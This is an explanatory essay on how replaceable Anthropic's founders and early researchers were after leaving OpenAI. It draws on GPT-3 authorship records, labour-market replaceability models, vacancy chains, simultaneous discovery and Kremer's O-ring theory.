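# How replaceable were Anthropic's founders and early researchers?

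## Who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and what "replaceable" means

A group of people from OpenAI started Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, in January 2021. Several of them had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, and people who follow AI have argued ever since about how much their departure changed. Some think other researchers would have done much the same work at about the same time, while others think hardly anyone else could have done it. A third view is that the founders' talent matters less than the new company itself, which brought extra people into the field.

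### Language models, GPT-3 and scaling laws

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the words before it. In pre-training, its developers run a large amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and change the numbers slightly at each step to improve the predictions. A large language model has billions of parameters, and pre-training one takes thousands of chips and a team that can keep them all working on the same calculation.

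Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 required 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³, operations. That was more than nine times the figure for Google's T5-11B, which used the next most computation in the paper's comparison. GPT-3 could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. A user typed in a few worked examples of a task, such as translation or three-digit addition, and the model continued the pattern.

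The reason for building something so large was a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. A model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation:

L ≈ a × C⁻ᵇ

L is the loss, C is the computation spent on training, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%. Brown and colleagues found that the trend largely held up to the full size of GPT-3, with perhaps a slight bend at the end. Such a law lets a laboratory estimate how much a very expensive model will reduce the loss before paying to train it. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who made that forecast for GPT-3, later co-founded Anthropic.

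### The departures

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. The company credited him with work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction together with Ilya Sutskever. It said that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues", whom it did not name, were planning a new project that would probably do less product development and more research. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said he looked forward to working with the new venture.

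Commenters in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, kept a running list of departures. Jack Clark and Chris Olah announced theirs on Twitter. The writer Gwern reported that Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had also left. According to their LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. Commenters also named two people who left but did not join Anthropic: Jacob Jackson, who had a project of his own, and Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment team (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend). Ten of the twelve people named in the thread joined Anthropic. The commenters missed Jared Kaplan, Danny Hernandez and Kamal Ndousse, who bring the founding group to thirteen. That group consists of the co-founders and the OpenAI staff who joined them by mid-2021.

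*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic paper, provides a check on this list. Its 22 authors include twelve members of the founding group, everyone except Daniela Amodei, who became the company's president. The other ten came from outside the group, so by the end of its first year Anthropic was already much more than a group of former OpenAI employees.

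Anthropic has seven co-founders, though some published lists include an eighth, Ben Mann. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, refers to Dario and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders". Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, quotes a footnote in the filing that describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder" and leaves him out of the group that will control the founders' votes. The company had called him a co-founder less than two weeks earlier, and a spokesperson said the title was still fair. The seven also hold nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The distinction matters a great deal for control of the company but very little for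 replaceability, because Mann worked at Anthropic from its first month and OpenAI lost him whatever his title was.

| Member of the founding group | Role at OpenAI | Place among GPT-3's 31 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (co-founder) | Vice-president of research; designed and led the GPT-3 research | 31 |
| Daniela Amodei (co-founder) | Vice-president of safety and policy | not an author |
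| Tom Brown (co-founder) | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | 1 |
| Jack Clark (co-founder) | Policy director; led the analysis of GPT-3's ethical impacts | 26 |
| Jared Kaplan (co-founder) | Consultant, with a post at Johns Hopkins University; worked on scaling laws | 5 |
| Sam McCandlish (co-founder) | Led the analysis of how GPT-3 scales | 28 |
| Chris Olah (co-founder) | Head of the interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models | not an author |
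| Ben Mann | Worked on GPT-3's training system, experiments and data | 2 |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team; ran tests of GPT-3 with human judges | 10 |
| Tom Henighan | Safety team; helped build the software for testing GPT-3 | 14 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Member of staff | not an author |
| Danny Hernandez | Policy team | not an author |
| Kamal Ndousse | Member of staff | not an author |

The thirteen had more varied roles than the usual description, "the GPT-3 team", implies. Five are not listed as authors on the GPT-3 paper, and four worked in policy or managed policy work. They also left for different reasons, though disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over safety and direction was a prominent one.

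### How much of the GPT-3 team left

Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors (26%) joined Anthropic in 2021. They were 1st, 2nd, 5th, 10th, 14th, 26th, 28th and 31st in the list that Brown and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. Machine learning papers usually list the people who did most of the hands-on work first and the senior people last, with the project leader often in the final place. People from both ends of this list joined Anthropic. Four authors shared first place as equal contributors. Two of them, Brown and Mann, left, and the other two were Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah.

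Author order is a crude guide to contribution, but the paper also lists who did what, so one can count the departures task by task.

| Task on GPT-3 | People credited | Joined Anthropic in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the large models and the system for training them across many chips | 7 | 3 |
| Running the pre-training experiments | 4 | 3 |
| Forecasting the gains from scale | 2 | 2 |
| Collecting and cleaning the training data | 2 | 1 |
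| Building the test tasks and the software for them | 8 | 6 |
| Tuning OpenAI's computer clusters for the largest models | 6 | 0 |

The loss was therefore very uneven. No one in the last row went to Anthropic, and neither did Scott Gray, who wrote the fast low-level code for the chips, or Alec Radford, who first showed that language models can learn from a few examples. But OpenAI lost most of the people who had planned GPT-3's training and run the experiments. Someone could cite 26% to argue that the damage was small, or three out of four to argue that it was severe. Both figures are correct, but neither measures replaceability, because a statement of contributions lists the people who did a job and doesn't include those who could have done it but were busy with other work. The list also leaves out some people with relevant skills. Brown and colleagues thank OpenAI's whole infrastructure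 and supercomputing staff, and David Luan for early help in scaling up the project, but these acknowledgments did not include authorship.

### What it means to replace someone

Suppose a mathematics teacher gets 20 pupils a year through an exam they would fail without a teacher. If she had never taken the job, the school would have hired the next-best applicant, who would have got 15 of them through. That alternative course of events is a counterfactual. The teacher's replaceability is the share of her contribution that others would have supplied in the counterfactual, which is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The difference she makes is five passes, though anyone who counts passes in her classroom will credit her with all 20.

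Now suppose she leaves to open her own school, and the next-best applicant takes her old job. The question "Was she replaceable?" could then mean any of three things.

"Replaceable" might mean only that OpenAI could fill the posts, which one can mostly check from hiring records and organisation charts. OpenAI filled part of the gap on the day of the announcement, when it gave Mira Murati a wider role that included research. Some of the thirteen did not leave an ordinary vacancy. Kaplan, for example, was a consultant with a university post, and a company that loses such a consultant may never advertise for another.

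"Replaceable" can also mean that the new teacher is as good as the old one. For OpenAI, the question is then whether the people it hired or promoted to do the work of those who left produced as much as the founding group would have produced by staying. This is harder to establish because we can't observe what the group would have done had it stayed. A company can fill every vacancy within a month and still be worse off for years. It can also end up better off if the person promoted had been held back, in which case replaceability exceeds 100%.

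Or one might ask whether more pupils now pass in the whole town, which can't be worked out from the old school's results alone. Assume that the teacher gets another 20 pupils through at her new school, and that these pupils had no teacher before. If her replacement was not teaching anywhere until he took her old post, the town gains 15 passes a year. If he came from a neighbouring school where he was already getting 15 pupils through, and that school cannot find anyone else, the town gains nothing. In both cases, the old school has filled the post and has five fewer passes. When each post goes to someone who leaves another post, the resulting series of openings is called a vacancy chain. The town's gain depends on whether that chain ends with someone who is new to teaching.

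For AI the corresponding question is whether the world's total research effort changed. The relevant counterfactual is the world in which nobody founded Anthropic, and the change is a sum of differences:

change in total effort = (founders' output at Anthropic − their output otherwise) + (replacement hires' output at OpenAI − their output otherwise) + the same difference for everyone else who changed jobs as a result

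The first term is easy to overlook. The founders kept training and studying large language models after leaving OpenAI, so what OpenAI lost was not automatically lost to the world. Total research effort could have stayed the same or risen even if OpenAI could never replace them. The reverse mistake, probably just as common, is to infer from OpenAI's later success that founding Anthropic made no difference. That success is some evidence that OpenAI filled the posts well, but very weak evidence for that conclusion, because the people who filled them would otherwise have been doing something else.

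Total effort also has to be split into capabilities research, which makes AI models more able, and safety research, which tries to make them do what people intend and to understand or limit their dangers. A new company could add to both or draw people out of one and into the other, and someone who worries about the dangers of AI will judge those outcomes very differently. The split is hard to apply to the people on the roster, since they had worked on both kinds of research and Dario Amodei had led both.

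Any percentage put on replaceability also depends on the period it covers. If the new teacher needs two years to match the old one, the old teacher is much less replaceable over one year than over ten, so a claim that "someone else would have done it" is incomplete without a date. In a field growing this fast, a year's delay could matter.

The second is the number of people who leave together. A school that loses one mathematics teacher can hire the best applicant, but a school that loses most of its mathematics department at once also has to hire weaker applicants, and has fewer experienced teachers left to train them. Each teacher can therefore be 75% replaceable alone while the department as a whole is much less replaceable. OpenAI in early 2021 was closer to the second school, at least for pre-training. Brown and colleagues credit four people with GPT-3's pre-training experiments, and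 all of them except Nick Ryder went to Anthropic.

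## The view that others would have done the founders' work

Some people who follow AI doubt that these departures slowed progress much. OpenAI had money, computers and a name that attracted applicants, so it could fill the posts. A successor could also look up much of what the founders knew. OpenAI's researchers had published GPT-3's architecture, the mix of its training data, and the batch size and learning rate for each of eight model sizes, and Kaplan, McCandlish and others had published the scaling laws. DeepMind and several other groups also had GPT-3-like models of their own by the end of 2021. If this view is right, language models would have improved at about the same pace even if the thirteen had left AI altogether.

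People usually make this argument about a single employee. In *Anonymous advice*, published by 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, 11 experts discuss whether someone who worries about AI should take a job that makes it more capable. One expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by 1/6,000. Another wrote that "the marginal impact of an engineer or researcher is usually small". By the NeurIPS count, the whole founding group of 13 makes up about 0.2% of the field. But the expert who proposed the calculation said it doesn't apply to large actors such as significant labs. Also, very few conference authors had ever trained anything like GPT-3.

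Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI at about the same time as the founders but did not join them, has argued in more detail that others would have done his own work. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. In the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano answered that "replaceability is a huge correction term here". He thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done the same thing or something equally good, so one should ask how much sooner investment came because of the work.

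Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including some early training of language models, put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He estimated the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent, and thought it might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days. He called them wild guesses, and there is reason to suspect they are low because he was defending his record against people who thought it harmful, though he knew the team and the work. He and Habryka disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Christiano thought AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks later.

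### Why 80,000 Hours retreated from the argument

The argument comes from a debate about how much good a person does by taking a job. In *Replaceability*, Jeff Kaufman (2012) imagined a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, or about 4,000 in a full career, and retires at 47 instead of 70. Her colleagues work somewhat more while the hospital hires someone else, and other surgeons save the 2,000 patients she would have saved.

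80,000 Hours used the same reasoning in its early days, and sometimes suggested that the direct effect of taking a job is typically near zero. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). He still held that people do less good or harm than their direct effect suggests, but he withdrew the claim that the direct effect can therefore be ignored. He argued that the employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, that the top candidate is often much better than the next, and that the person who would otherwise have taken the job does something else instead. Even a replaceability of 50% leaves a large effect, because "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". Todd worried that the simple version of the argument had put people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

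The charity's advice on AI companies changed in a similar way. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* warned that making AI more capable was probably harmful overall, but did not discuss whether someone else would do the work anyway. The August 2024 update, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), said the argument that someone else would do it was not that strong. It said that an offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the job better than the next person on the list, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the companies are short of talent.

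The point about job offers applies more strongly to the founders, who had led projects at OpenAI and were not just the best of a batch of applicants. The point about salaries is weaker here because it describes the market of 2024, after ChatGPT had led every large technology company to look for the same people. It is little evidence of how hard it was to hire in early 2021.

### What one departure costs the field

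Economists have a standard model for estimating how many jobs an occupation loses when a worker leaves it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies the same model to someone who joins an occupation.

Suppose N people work in a field. Let s be the labour supply elasticity, the percentage rise in people able and willing to do the job when its pay rises by 1%. Let d be the labour demand elasticity, the percentage fall in people employers want when pay rises by 1%. One person now leaves the field for good. Employers compete for those who remain, and pay rises by a small fraction p. The higher pay attracts s × N × p people who would otherwise have done something else, and it leads employers to give up d × N × p posts. Pay stops rising when the newcomers and the abandoned posts together account for the one vacancy:

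s × N × p + d × N × p = 1

So N × p = 1/(s + d), which gives

newcomers = s/(s + d)

jobs lost = d/(s + d)

If an employer creates one new post instead, pay again rises until newcomers and posts abandoned elsewhere add up to one. The equation is the same, but this time the newcomers are a net gain, so employment rises by s/(s + d). With d = 1 the results are:

| Supply elasticity s | Jobs lost when one person leaves the field | Jobs gained when an employer adds one post |
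|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

These fractions of a job are averages. If four people leave the field one after another and s = 3, employers will on average fill three of the posts with newcomers and leave one unfilled. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a new entrant who pushes the going wage down from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is a 50% chance that some employer will hire one more person at $15.00 but not at $15.01, the expected gain is half a job.

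The two columns always add up to one, so no one can consistently believe both that the founders were easy to replace and that Anthropic only moved existing researchers around. If the founders were easy to replace because many capable people were waiting for a chance, then s was high, and a new company's posts would also bring many people into the field. If Anthropic only moved existing researchers around, then s was low, and the field could not easily have replaced the founders had they quit AI.

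The elasticities are very hard to measure. 80,000 Hours cites a supply elasticity of 1.4 for teachers at individual Norwegian schools. For nurses at individual hospitals, one study estimated it at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one at 0.1. With d = 1, an elasticity of 3.8 means that newcomers offset 79% of a departure, and 0.1 means they offset 9%. If estimates vary this much for nurses, of whom there are millions, a precise figure for people who can train large language models would not be very reliable. Todd guessed, in a comment on a post by the blogger Ben Kuhn, that one more worker usually adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs, and it is hard to be much more precise without knowing the occupation.

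Those studies also measure the supply of workers to one employer. A hospital that pays more can attract nurses from the hospital across town, but the profession can grow only if people train as nurses or return to nursing. Supply to OpenAI was likewise more elastic than supply to AI research as a whole, so OpenAI's posts could be easy to fill even if AI researchers were scarce.

### Fixed headcount

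The case for replaceability is strongest when an employer has decided on the number of posts and will pay whatever it takes to fill them. Then d = 0, the formula for jobs lost gives 0/(s + 0) = 0, and a newcomer replaces each person who leaves. Medical training in Britain is close to this, because the number of places is nearly fixed and more qualified people apply than can get in. If one applicant drops out, another gets the place. In practice, replacement is not quite complete, because a post may stand empty for a while and the next applicant may be a little worse. Replacement also requires a willing and able candidate, and if s is zero too, no salary will attract one.

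Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* described the opposite case, which he called threshold hiring. Some firms, such as the trading company Jane Street, have no quota and hire everyone who is good enough. Each good applicant adds one employee, so d is in effect infinite, and a whole job is lost when an applicant goes elsewhere. A commenter named Paul replied that the threshold moves. As more good people enter finance, the profit from hiring another falls and firms become choosier, so over time the result gets closer to what the ordinary formula gives.

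OpenAI in 2021 plausibly resembled both. A company that has decided to train a successor to GPT-3 needs someone to lead the work, and it won't cancel the project because that person costs 20% more, so d was probably close to zero for the leading posts. OpenAI may have used something more like a threshold when hiring good researchers in general. If so, it would have filled the founders' posts quickly, often by promotion, and been left short of a researcher at a lower level, because it couldn't find another one it wanted to hire.

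### Vacancy chains

A vacancy chain that starts at OpenAI might run through DeepMind and then a university before it ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer with an opening has a 60% chance of hiring from another AI group, a 30% chance of hiring someone new to the field, and a 10% chance of giving up the post. A hire from another group creates a vacancy there, so the chain continues until an employer hires a newcomer or gives up the post. Hiring a newcomer is three times as likely, so the field loses an average of a quarter of a researcher per departure, as in the table's row for s = 3. The average chain includes 1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5 openings. If laboratories hired from one another more often, the chain would get longer, but the average loss would stay the same as long as hiring a newcomer remained three times as likely as giving up the post.

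Poaching therefore does not increase the total, but it does affect where the loss falls. A rich laboratory can outbid a poorer one, so the post that finally goes unfilled is likely to be at a university or a less ambitious company. A defender of replaceability can say that the world gave up only the least valuable work anyone along the chain of hires was doing, which is a much smaller loss than the work of GPT-3's leaders. This reply is good, but only if the people along the chain can do one another's jobs. If only DeepMind's most experienced people could step in at OpenAI, and nobody could replace them, the loss would fall on DeepMind, another frontier lab.

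### Simultaneous discovery

Even if nobody had filled the founders' posts, another laboratory might have made the same advances. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas made the general case in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that an invention requires able people and a culture that already has the components. They thought a large population always has able people, so somebody will combine the components once they exist.

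Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries have a single author only because rivals dropped the work when they saw the result in print. He still left room for genius. Other people independently made 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but it took about 30 people to do it, so on this account no one person could have replaced him, though many together could.

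A long list of multiple discoveries is weaker evidence of replaceability than it looks. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two or more men will reach for the same apple in 264 cases, and exactly two will in 184 of those. Merton had studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them with exactly two discoverers, so chance reproduces his pattern quite well. But another 368 apples, 58% of those that anyone reaches for, will have only one man reaching for them, and without him nobody would pick that apple. There can therefore be hundreds of simultaneous discoveries even if most discoveries depend, at least for the time being, on one person or team.

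GPT-3 had already shown AI researchers in 2021 what to pursue, which supports the case for replaceability. The GPT-3-like models that followed are examples of imitation rather than simultaneous discovery, because their developers had read OpenAI's paper. They suggest that others could have built a larger GPT-3 once the founders had left OpenAI, but they don't show that others would have come up with ideas that nobody had yet published.

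RLHF shows how hard it is to find cases of others doing the founders' work independently. Habryka objected to Christiano that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he said didn't count because its staff were largely the same people. He overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind had trained with human feedback and described in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior authors, had worked on the technique at OpenAI before he moved to DeepMind.

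### Ability and time

The elasticity formula counts the number of people employed, though 80,000 Hours acknowledges that output matters more. 80,000 Hours also treats all workers in the market as about equally skilled, which implies that OpenAI would be no worse off if a new graduate replaced Dario Amodei. Critics of the replaceability argument reasonably find this absurd.

Its defenders can answer that the graduate would fill the lowest post rather than Amodei's, because everyone else would move up a step. Suppose a company has three posts, and each person's output is their ability times the weight of their post. The weights are 10, 5 and 1, because decisions about a huge training run matter more than decisions about a small test. The three people have abilities of 10, 9 and 8, so total output is 100 + 45 + 8 = 153. If the leader goes, the other two move up, and a newcomer with an ability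 of 7 takes the lowest post, output falls to 90 + 40 + 7 = 137. The leader had produced 100 but the company loses only 16, which makes the leader 84% replaceable.

This answer depends on a strong second-in-command. If the abilities are 10, 5 and 4 and the newcomer's is 3, the same reshuffle cuts output from 129 to 73, and replaceability drops to 44%. The supply of newcomers is the same in both cases, but the gap between the best person and the next best is larger here, and no elasticity measures that gap. If the gap was large, the founders could have been hard to replace even in a field with thousands of eager applicants.

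The formula also compares the market before a departure with the market after it has settled. That takes time because pay has to rise, people have to notice, and some of them have to spend years learning the work. If s was 0.5 in early 2021 and rose to 3 as more people trained, each person who left the field would have reduced it by two-thirds of a researcher at first and by a quarter of a researcher later. The replaceability argument is therefore weakest over the first year or two.

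The usual reply is that a delay is temporary and may be short. Nick Ryder, Alec Radford and Scott Gray, who had worked on GPT-3, were still at OpenAI, so it did not have to wait for new researchers to be trained. Christiano likewise measured his influence in days. But his estimate is for a case in which he alone did something else, while Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and the others carried on. When the founders left, several of the people best placed to cover for any one of them were leaving too.

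## The view that the founders were hard to replace

People who think the founders were hard to replace point out that few people in 2021 both understood machine learning and could run a program on thousands of machines, although plenty of researchers could do the first and plenty of engineers the second. Those few had learned much of the work by doing it, and Anthropic's founders had done it together for years. On this view, OpenAI could hire able successors and still lose a lot, because training a large model has many steps and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result.

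### Machine learning on thousands of chips

A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip. During training, the chips usually store about 16 bytes for each parameter, which hold its value and several running records that the training program uses to adjust it. For 175 billion parameters, this comes to 2.8 trillion bytes. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chip, which had at most 32 billion bytes of memory, so one copy of the model needed at least 88 chips. Engineers have to split the model into pieces and make the chips exchange results at every step, and each chip has to wait for the slowest one.

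Chips also break. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every four to five hours. A search engine can keep running without the broken machine, but a training run usually stops, so the engineers need software that replaces the chip and restarts the run from the last saved copy of the model.

Some decisions require both kinds of expertise. Chips are idle less if developers feed the model more text at each training step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the step and the extra computation is wasted. In 2018 McCandlish, Kaplan and Dario Amodei found a way to estimate that amount from measurements of the model during training.

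Hardly anyone at a university could practise this. The journalist Karen Hao reports that before GPT-3, doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten chips a luxury, and researchers called a model large if it used a few dozen. So almost all the experience was in a handful of companies.

Oliver Habryka once wrote that he had heard Dario Amodei took two of OpenAI's four top engineers with him. Habryka gave no names, and said he did not know the details and might be wrong about the wider picture. Two of GPT-3's four joint first authors, Brown and Mann, did go to Anthropic, and the rumour may just be a retelling of that.

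### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Much of the craft of training large models was tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and do not write down in papers or code. OpenAI had published a description of how it trained GPT-3, but it kept the training code private, and its researchers said little about failed experiments.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, showed how much published instructions can leave out. He interviewed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser developed at a Canadian laboratory. None succeeded using written sources alone, and neither did anyone whose only adviser had never built the laser. Those who succeeded had been in contact, often over a long period, with someone who had a working one.

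Learning to build large models seems to carry a similar cost. An experienced team probably uses about three times as much computation for a whole project as for its final training run. A researcher at an AI company who had worked on such models said it wouldn't be shocking if a team learning from scratch needed ten times the final run's computation for its experiments, though perhaps less. GPT-3's final run probably cost about $12 million in computing, but could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. At $12 million, an experienced team would pay about $36 million for the whole project. A new team that needed ten times the final run's computation for experiments would pay about $130 million, including the final run.

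One weakness of the comparison with lasers is that people can copy software exactly. By the end of 2020, Nvidia and Microsoft had both released free programs for splitting a model across many chips, so a newcomer could download part of what the GPT-3 team had worked out for itself. Later teams also used their chips more efficiently. By published figures, GPT-3's chips ran at 21% of their maximum speed, while Meta's 2022 copy of GPT-3 reached 47%. Laboratories measure this differently and Meta had newer chips, but the gap gives little reason to think that outsiders couldn't learn the skills.

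### The decision to build something so large

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic, argues that Dario Amodei and his collaborators decided to train large models on text at a scale nobody else was prepared to attempt, and that progress would have been slower without them. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

Ellen relies on Hao's account of how GPT-3 began. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted that it would work, and some argued for growing the models more gradually, but Amodei insisted. Even after GPT-3 appeared, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade the company's leaders to pool their computers for one giant model, and researchers at Meta asked for more resources and did not get them.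 A successor who only knew how to train GPT-3 would not have had Amodei's willingness to commit a supercomputer to a model that might fail.

This is good evidence that such conviction was rare in 2019, but weaker evidence that only Amodei's group had it. Ellen calls his own article one-sided, and he concedes that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling of OpenAI's language models and that Alec Radford led the work jointly with Amodei. Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, all backed the plan for GPT-3, and all three stayed at OpenAI when Amodei's group left. Hao gives the credit to OpenAI as a whole, including its rich backers and Altman's talent for raising money.

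Conviction also became much more common once GPT-3 had worked. DeepMind finished Gopher, a model stronger than GPT-3, in December 2020, the month Amodei left. The idea had reached DeepMind partly through Geoffrey Irving, who came from OpenAI in 2019 with a memo arguing for larger language models. So Ellen's argument applies best to the years before the founders left, because a successor in 2021 would have been continuing an approach that had already worked.

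### A team with a history

The founders had worked together for years. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah wrote a paper on AI safety together in 2016, when they were both at Google. Amodei and Tom Brown worked with Paul Christiano on learning from human preferences in 2017. The scaling-law paper of January 2020 had ten authors, five of whom (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Amodei) joined Anthropic a year later.

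According to the investment research site Contrary Research, one of the founders later explained that the group believed models would keep improving almost without limit as developers added computation, but that more computation would not by itself give a model good values. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," the founder said. That trust seems to have lasted, since the same seven co-founders still jointly controlled the company when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a Chinese profile of the firm.

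People who have learned to work together get more done than equally able strangers. Economists call the difference team-specific capital, and they have tried to measure it by studying cases where a scientist died or a team broke up. An employer can't replace it by hiring, because even an excellent new colleague starts without it. Altman, at least, thought Dario Amodei was worth keeping and tried to persuade him to stay.

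A team of 25 has 300 pairs of colleagues. If five people leave together for a competitor, 190 pairs remain at the old company, 10 move to the new one, and the other 100 are split between the two. By this count, Anthropic preserved only a small part of the working relationships that OpenAI lost, though that part may have been the most productive, since people choose whom to leave with. If the five had gone to five different employers, those 10 pairs would have been split up too.

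### The O-ring model

How much a slightly worse successor matters depends on how people's work combines. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one account of this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The theory is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986, even though thousands of other parts had worked.

In Kremer's model, each person has a reliability q between 0 and 1. It is the share of the project's value that survives, on average, that person's part of the work. A reliability of 0.95 can mean that the person ruins the project one time in 20, or that they always take 5% off its value. Leaving out the cost of equipment, a project with n people and a full value of V has

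output = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

On a core team of 25, about the size of GPT-3's, replacing five people with others who are each 5% less reliable would multiply output by 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, a drop of about 23%. If the 25 people's contributions were equal and simply added up, the same replacements would reduce output by 5 × 5% ÷ 25 = 1%.

| People replaced, out of 25 | Loss if reliabilities multiply | Loss if contributions add up |
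|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 25 | 72% | 5% |

A realistic estimate is that five of the founders were hard to replace. Dario Amodei, Brown, Mann, Kaplan and McCandlish were the members of the founding group who had built GPT-3, run its training or forecast how much it would improve with scale.

The table also helps explain why people disagree so sharply about the founders. Someone can accept that each successor would be 95% as good and still expect heavy damage, because the missing 5% comes off the whole project instead of one person's share. But five separate losses of 5% would add up to 25%, slightly more than the 23% in the table, so multiplication does not explain why it would be worse for five people to leave together. Any extra damage has to come from something else, such as broken working relationships or a lack of experienced colleagues to cover the gap.

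Contributions to a training run combine more like multiplication than addition, because everybody's work goes into the same set of parameters. If the developers make the adjustments at each step too large, the model can stop learning, even if the data is clean. A fault in the code that splits the model across chips can corrupt every layer. Work on testing is closer to addition, since a poor test of translation doesn't make the arithmetic test any worse. Most of the people who built GPT-3's tests joined Anthropic, and much of that work was additive in this way. OpenAI's research as a whole is also closer to addition, since a failed language model doesn't ruin a project on images.

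Even within a training run, a purely multiplicative model exaggerates the damage from a single mistake. GPT-3's developers meant to remove any text that overlapped with their tests from the training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model was too expensive. The bug made some of the test results doubtful, and the team had to do extra checks, but GPT-3 was still the most capable language model anyone had published.

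Teams also catch mistakes, because developers try out their settings on small models first, read one another's code and save copies of the model as it trains. Suppose these precautions catch four out of five of the successors' additional mistakes. Each successor then reduces output by 1% instead of 5%, and five successors together reduce it by 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

A company with enough money can also try again. If the chance of a successful run drops to 77% of what it was, the average number of attempts needed rises by about 29%. For a run that costs $12 million, this adds roughly $3.5 million to the cost of each success, which OpenAI could afford. The delay would probably have hurt OpenAI more than the expense, especially if the team had to wait for computers or spend months finding the fault.

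Kremer also concluded from the formula that the most reliable people gather in the same few places over time, because stronger teams gain more from them and can pay them more. Suppose a project is worth $100 million if nothing goes wrong. Raising one person's reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 adds $4 million if the rest of the team has a combined reliability of 0.8, but only $2 million if the rest has 0.4. OpenAI could have outbid most employers for a successor to Brown or McCandlish, but the best candidates would usually have been on another strong team already, and that team would also have lost a lot if they left.

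### Anthropic's first large models

The founders soon had to show what they could do without OpenAI's code, trained models or supercomputer, none of which they could take with them. In December 2021, eleven months after Anthropic began, Askell and colleagues described a series of the company's language models. The largest had 52 billion parameters, and the company had trained it on 400 billion tokens. Training it took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations (6 × 52 billion × 400 billion), 40% of the figure for GPT-3.

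Anthropic's model used less than half as much training computation as GPT-3, but it was probably very close in quality because it was a smaller model trained on more text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, found that developers had been making their models too big for the amount of text they used. The paper's formula predicts a model's loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. If both models had learned from the same kind of text, the formula would predict losses within 1% of each other.

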